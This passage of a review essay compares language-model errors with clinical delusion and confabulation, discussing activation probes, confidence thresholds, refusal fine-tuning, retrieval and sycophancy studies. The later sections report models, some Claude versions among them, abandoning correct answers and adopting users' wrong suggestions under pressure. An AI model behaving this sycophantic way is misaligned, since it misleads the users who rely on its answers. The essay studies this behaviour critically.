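| Wording alone | 0.98 | 0.77 | Not applicable |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
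| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Most of DRIFT's apparent success had come from how HaluEval was built.

The study treats HaluBench as a fair test. DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged about 0.88 on it across 12 models, which is the study's best evidence that activations carry a sign of error. However, predictions from wording alone scored 0.77 on it, so the test may be less fair than the study suggests.

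They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which consists of answers that models wrote from source documents, but their own results include one method at 0.78 and one at 0.39. The errors in RAGTruth are faithfulness errors, and activations that reveal a missing fact may reveal little about the misuse of a source. A simpler explanation, at least for DRIFT, is that it averages the activations over the whole answer, which could hide the signal from one unsupported phrase.

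The neuron studies by Vaddi and Vaddi and by Cavus and colleagues avoid this fault because the models wrote their own answers. But a classifier can also score well by detecting how hard a question is. When Kazei tried to predict whether Qwen's answers would be right, adding activations to information about the question improved the predictions by no more than about three percentage points.

### Clinical lines, subject lines or neither

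The internal divisions that researchers have found so far don't match clinical categories, and match subject matter only loosely. The best-supported divisions are between familiar and unfamiliar names, and between refusing and attempting an answer. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found for familiar names work for songs as well as cities. In the neuron studies, classifiers performed better on a new subject than on a new type of task.

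How well a sign of error carries over to other questions also depends on the model. Kazei trained probes on one set of factual questions to distinguish right answers from all other responses, including refusals, and then applied them to two other sets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept 81 per cent of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the advantage disappeared. The Llama probes also kept most of their advantage within a single set of questions when Kazei left out the refusals, so this model seems to have separate signals for refusing and for being wrong.

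In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) uses a clinical name but classifies errors by the text of the answers, not the model's activations. Marín calls an answer a confabulation if its content falls outside what a suitable answer on the topic would contain, as an invented institution might. If the question is about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is not a confabulation by this definition, because it looks just like a right answer. Marín predicts that a detector based on such comparisons can't catch it. Farquhar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues had already given conflicting technical definitions of confabulation, so this is a third.

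None of these studies labelled errors by clinical category and then checked whether the categories differed inside one model. Researchers could do this by asking a model short questions in a single format and collecting words it miscopied, facts it made up and misconceptions it repeated every time. They could then train a classifier to detect each type of error from the model's internal activations and test it on new topics. If each classifier detected its own type but not the other two, the clinical distinctions would have some basis in the network.

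## Confident errors that have been called delusions

The model error most like a delusion is a misconception that the model repeats every time it is asked. Researchers who call model errors delusions have mostly looked at how confident the model is in a wrong answer. A psychiatrist would also want to know how the patient responds to proof that the belief is false.

### Conviction and resistance to evidence

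The DSM-5 requires a delusion to be resistant to contrary evidence. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* describes two cases of this resistance. A young woman who believed she was dead agreed that dead people don't usually move and talk, and that she was doing both, but she didn't change her mind. Another woman believed that a man loved her and meant to propose. She went on believing it after he told her on the phone that he didn't love her and could barely remember who she was.

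But patients' conviction can rise and fall, and they don't always act on it. One man said the nurses wanted to poison him but ate the food they gave him.

The resistance also seems to be selective, since someone can apparently hold a delusion and still readily change their mind about when an event happened. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012) asked 30 patients with schizophrenia and 30 healthy people to date 35 events, such as the death of Marilyn Monroe, and then showed them someone else's estimates. The patients' average error fell from 30.4 to 16.4 years, and the healthy group's from 28.2 to 15.8. The patients were no more confident than the healthy group at the start, and they gave more weight to the other person's estimates. The patients were all stable and on medication, and two had no delusions at the time, so patients in an acute episode might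 be less flexible.

### Two faults or one

The two-factor theory holds that one fault suggests the delusional idea and another prevents the patient from rejecting it. Its main example is the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a loved one. Most people have a stronger involuntary bodily response to familiar faces than to strangers' faces. Capgras patients do not, so a man's wife may look right to him but not feel familiar. This is the first fault, and it explains where the idea of an impostor comes from.

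It can't be the whole explanation, because people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, also lack the difference but don't develop the delusion. Supporters of the theory therefore infer a second fault. Some think a reasoning bias makes the patient accept the impostor idea. Others think accepting the idea is reasonable after such a strange experience, and the fault is in keeping it as evidence against it builds up.

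*Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* describes the two-factor theory as probably the current orthodoxy, although one of its authors has argued elsewhere that the second factor is unnecessary. Prediction-error theories also involve only one process, in which the brain treats trivial mismatches between expectation and input as important. The colours of the doors on a street might then seem to carry a message. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* argues that the two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they describe delusions at different levels.

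For a model, the theory suggests asking separately why the wrong answer was likely and why the model still gives it when the context contains better evidence. Measuring confidence can help with the first question but doesn't answer the second.

### A threshold for delusion in models

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind *HAD*, define a delusion as a wrong answer with abnormally high confidence. Their threshold is the model's average confidence in its correct answers to the same set of questions:

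τ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the confidence of the i-th correct answer and n is the number of correct answers. A wrong answer is a delusion if its confidence is above τ, and an ordinary hallucination (in the machine-learning sense) if it isn't.

Suppose a model gets five questions right, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50, which average 0.80. It gets four others wrong, with confidences of 0.90, 0.82, 0.60 and 0.30. The first two errors count as delusions because their confidences are above that average. If the model's confidence in the fifth right answer had been 0.95 instead of 0.50, the average would have been 0.89, and the error at 0.82 would not have counted as a delusion, even though the model gave the same wrong answer with the same confidence.

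Xu and colleagues measured confidence in five ways. The table shows how many of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on the trivia collection TriviaQA counted as delusions by each measure.

| Measure of confidence | Share of errors that count as delusions |
|---|---|
| How often repeated answers agree | 20.1% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 25.5% |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 35.3% |
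| Percentage the model states along with its answer | 62.0% |
| Percentage the model states when asked afterwards | 69.1% |

The answers were the same throughout, so about half or more of the errors change category between the first measure and the last. Under the first measure, the error of the model that always answers "Sydney" gets a third label, delusion, unless the model's correct answers are all unanimous too.

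The measures also disagree about larger models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of errors that count as delusions is much higher when measured by agreement (53.2 per cent) but lower when measured by the percentage stated along with the answer (38.8 per cent). In Mistral 7B, 92 per cent of errors count as delusions when measured by the percentage stated afterwards, which leaves few ordinary errors for comparison.

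Xu and colleagues also averaged three of the measures, which reduced the share counted as delusions for Llama 3.1 8B to 16.7 per cent. This changed only how the answers were labelled, and they were as wrong as before, although Xu and colleagues describe it as reducing delusions.

Different measures of a model's conviction can move in opposite directions during a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked several of these measures in Qwen2.5-7B. When the user simply asked the model to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the probability of its answer rose by 0.14. Conviction isn't a single quantity in patients either, as the man who ate the supposedly poisoned food shows, but a psychiatrist can weigh what he says against what he does, which a fixed threshold on one measure cannot do.

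### Refusal and fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues tested whether delusions are harder to remove than ordinary errors. First they gave models six prompts that encouraged them, with varying strength, to say "I don't know". Then they fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 10,000 trivia questions, with "I don't know" in place of the wrong answers. They varied the share of "I don't know" examples from 10 to 90 per cent. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then refused to answer TriviaQA questions.

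| Condition | Delusions | Ordinary errors | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that encouraged refusal least | 2.4% | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Prompt that encouraged refusal most | 40.3% | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 10% "I don't know" | 21.7% | 43.9% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuning, 50% "I don't know" | 72.7% | 91.3% | 56.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 90% "I don't know" | 96.2% | 99.1% | 93.4% |

The model refused delusions less often in every row, though the gap nearly closes once it refuses almost everything.

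The paper contradicts itself about larger models. It says that models refuse delusions less often than ordinary errors in all settings, but then says that, as models grow, the refusal rate for delusions "still consistently surpasses" the rate for ordinary errors. The second statement is probably a slip, because the next sentence concludes that models are less likely to reject delusions. The detailed results support that conclusion for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but they don't cover larger models.

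We can also use the last column to estimate how often the model refused questions it had originally answered correctly. With the strictest prompt, it refused about a third of them, compared with 40 per cent of the questions that had produced delusions. We would expect similar rates if refusal depends largely on confidence.

Fine-tuning was somewhat better at separating delusions from correct answers. When 50 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were "I don't know" examples, the model refused 73 per cent of the questions that had produced delusions and a little under half of those it had answered correctly. Delusions are by definition more confident than the average correct answer, so confidence alone can't explain this difference. The model must contain other information about which of its confident answers are wrong.

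### Reflection, retrieval and voting

In another test, Xu and colleagues showed models their own earlier answers and told them to reply "I insist" only if they found nothing to improve. The models insisted on delusions more often than on ordinary errors. But the prompt only asked the models to reconsider and gave no evidence against their answers, so the test did not measure whether they would keep a delusion when shown proof that it was wrong.

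They also tried two methods that bring in outside information. One gave the model 20 retrieved passages for each question. The other, which they call multi-agent debating, compared the model's answer with those of three other models. The figures below are percentages of all the TriviaQA questions put to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Delusions | Ordinary errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 21.5 | 69.3 |
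| Retrieved passages | 2.6 | 6.9 | 88.2 |
| Keep answers that at least one other model gives | 4.3 | 7.6 | 58.8 |
| Keep answers that all three other models give | 1.2 | 1.5 | 31.1 |

The "debate" is a vote in which the models neither see each other's arguments nor change their answers. Software discards any answer that too few of the other models share. Requiring all three to agree removed most of the delusions but also more than half of the correct answers. When only one had to agree, 59 per cent of delusions remained, compared with 35 per cent of ordinary errors, probably because other models have learned some of the same misconceptions.

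Retrieval is the closest of these tests to the clinical criterion because it supplies evidence. It removed about two-thirds of both delusions and ordinary errors. In Mistral 7B, it removed 72 per cent of delusions and 55 per cent of ordinary errors. So these delusions persist when the model is asked to reconsider, but they aren't especially resistant to evidence, which is nearly the opposite of what the clinical term implies.

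### A kind of error or the top of a scale

When errors vary in confidence, some will always be more confident than the rest. To show that these are a separate kind of error, researchers would need to find a gap in the confidence scores or a different cause. The threshold used by Xu and colleagues does not show either, because they calculate it from the correct answers.

Some of the resistance follows almost directly from the definition. If a model gives an answer a very high probability, little probability is left for "I don't know". If it gives the same answer every time researchers sample it, it will probably give that answer again when they ask it to reflect. Kim and colleagues' definition of confabulation faced a similar charge of circularity.

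Better evidence about confidence and resistance comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, in which Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They hid its answer from it, told it that another model preferred the other option, and stated how accurate that model was. If Gemma's confidence is c and the adviser's accuracy is a, Bayes' rule gives the probability that Gemma's first answer is right:

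p = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

This falls below one half when c is less than a, so an ideal reasoner would switch only if its confidence were lower than the adviser's accuracy. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.8 should keep its answer when an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, because p = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
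|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma switched its answers far too readily, even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss. Its rate of switching fell sharply near these points, but the drop moved as the adviser became more accurate, so it doesn't mark a fixed boundary between answers Gemma abandons and answers it keeps.

Resistance also depended on whether Gemma could see its own earlier choice, apart from any effect of the answer or the evidence. It switched in response to contrary advice 39 per cent of the time when the choice was visible and 85 per cent of the time when it was hidden. A researcher could therefore make the same error look more like a delusion by showing the model its earlier answer.

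### Certainty and stored knowledge

*HACK*, by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), gives reason to doubt that confident errors share a cause, which would be possible even if they were just the top of a scale. It classifies errors by how certain the model is and whether the model has the correct fact stored.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fact stored | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
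| Correct fact missing | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Simhi and colleagues tested whether language models had stored a fact by asking them the same question six times. They counted the fact as stored if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong. They then asked about the stored facts again with different surrounding text, such as an instruction to be truthful or a story about two students taking a test. The models got between 3 and 14 per cent of these facts wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, normally answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

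They used steering to check the classification. For each type of error, they took the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers and added it to 48 attention heads. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly when the right answer is already stored. It corrected up to 22 per cent of errors where the right answer was stored and under 8 per cent of those where it was not.

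The difference was consistent across three models, but steering left most errors of both types uncorrected. Six wrong answers are also weak evidence that a fact is missing, since Kim and colleagues tried up to 30 rewordings before concluding that. Some facts in the "missing" group may have been stored, which could explain why steering corrected a few of those errors. Simhi and colleagues didn't steer the confident errors separately, so the experiment shows that stored knowledge matters for errors in general, but not whether it matters for confident ones in particular.

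Simhi and colleagues set their threshold for certainty differently from Xu and colleagues, choosing the value that minimises the total of confident errors and unconfident right answers. By this standard, between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors made despite knowledge were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The same confident errors tended to recur when the surrounding text changed, which Simhi and colleagues take as evidence that these errors aren't noise. But we would expect confident errors to recur more often than hesitant ones, so this result too follows partly from the definition.

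The errors that Xu and colleagues call "delusions" can fall in either row of the high-certainty column. Simhi and colleagues raise this objection, noting that earlier work on confident errors may mix certainty with a lack of knowledge. Even the "uninformed guess" category includes both falsehoods the model memorised and answers it made up.

Xu and colleagues showed experimentally how a memorised falsehood can become a delusion. They trained models on questions about fictional things and replaced some of the right answers with wrong ones. Delusions became more common as the share of wrong answers grew, and rose more steeply when the wrong answers to a question agreed with one another. In the two-factor theory's terms, the wrong answers in training are a first factor, since they explain where the wrong idea comes from.

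They also found delusions in a model trained only on correct answers, and suspected that interference from similar questions caused them. Removing questions that resembled the delusions, or had the same answers, cut delusions from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of all answers. As described, however, the filter would also have removed the questions on which the delusions occurred, so if the final test used the filtered set, some of the improvement came from dropping those questions.

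These causes call for different repairs. An engineer would correct the training data for a memorised falsehood, supply a document for a missing fact, and try steering or different wording for a fact the model has but doesn't use. Calling the error a delusion doesn't help the engineer choose between these repairs. The label does imply that detectors based on uncertainty will miss the error, but only because these errors are confident by definition. Simhi and colleagues found that such detectors did poorly on confident errors a model made despite knowing the answer, while probes on the model's activations did better.

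### Answers that survive asking but not telling

Tran's experiments separate confidence from resistance to evidence more clearly. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 of 200 trivia questions wrong, and got all 81 wrong again when asked a second time. Asking three more times corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When given the option to abstain, the model abstained on 94 per cent of these questions and answered none correctly, but it also abstained on 62 per cent of the questions it had been getting right.

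But when the user stated the correct answer, the model accepted it for 75 to 95 per cent of the 81, depending on the wording. Tran also gave four models a single sentence from a relevant document. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 per cent of such persistent errors, compared with at most 12 per cent for sentences that didn't. A belief given up this easily would hardly meet the clinical definition of a delusion.

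But a model can accept a correction without weighing evidence. When the user simply stated an answer in the second message, Qwen replaced 57 of its 81 wrong answers (70 per cent) with the correct one, and 77 of its 119 right answers (65 per cent) with a plausible wrong one. It mostly adopted the user's answer, at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

### Pressure on newer models

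Newer and larger models also abandon correct answers. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested what happened when the user replied "You are wrong!" to every answer.

| Model | Right answers at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 14 | 18 |

A contradiction that follows every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong, so a model is right to ignore it. Gemini mostly ignored it, while Claude dropped 71 per cent of its right answers. If a psychiatric comparison is needed, Claude's behaviour looks more like suggestibility than delusion.

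*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), covers more recent models and varies the strength of the evidence. The prompt included an answer suggested either by the user or by a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the cases, the suggestion was correct and the model's original answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of the user's suggestions and 98 per cent of the trustworthy source's. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 and 27 per cent, respectively.

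The models, which included two versions of GPT-5.6, followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When a trustworthy source and the user disagreed, they usually followed the source. Qwen was less discriminating and followed whatever answer it was given.

Opus 5 comes closest to the clinical picture because it also kept many wrong answers when a credible source offered the right one. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often a model changes its answer depends on both how strongly a suggestion influences it and how firmly it held its first answer. So Opus may give sources little weight, or it may have been very sure of its first answers. Its resistance also appears to be general, whereas the patients studied by Kaliuzhna and colleagues readily took advice on ordinary questions.

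Accepting bad suggestions and accepting good ones seem to be linked inside some models. In each of two smaller models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 parameters that most supported giving in to users. The models gave in less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that the link exists partly because models are cut off before they finish reasoning. When allowed longer replies, models of up to 8 billion parameters could resist empty challenges and still correct their own errors.

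Models can also abandon a right answer for a bad reason when the prompt contains all the evidence. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), a model chooses a candidate who has priority, and the prompt then withdraws the priority. If that candidate also has the highest score, the choice is still correct, but models often retract it.

### Errors that survive good feedback

*Feedback Friction*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), seems at first to show the opposite. They gave Claude 3.7 and several Llama models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each failure, another model that had the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. All the models stopped improving before they reached the accuracy the feedback should have made possible. Depending on the test, a classifier attributed 63 to 100 per cent of Claude's remaining errors to a failure to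 use clear and accurate feedback.

Some of this may be inability rather than resistance. A model can accept that its multiplication is wrong and still get it wrong again. But on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong, which is harder to explain as inability.

Confidence in the first answer didn't predict which errors would persist after feedback. This differs from what Kumaran and colleagues found, perhaps because their model only had to choose between two options, while the model here had to work out a new answer. If the result holds more widely, a confidence threshold would be a poor way to find errors that resist evidence.

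A closer match to a clinical delusion would be a false claim that a model maintains despite good evidence, even though equally good evidence changes its answers to other questions. The 5 to 25 per cent of Qwen's persistent errors that remained after a plain statement of the answer are candidates. So are the problems on which Jiang and colleagues' models got stuck, which differed between models. Neither study tested whether the same claim persists against several kinds of evidence, such as a document, an expert's correction and a worked proof. Researchers could test this with the errors they already have, and record the model's confidence separately.
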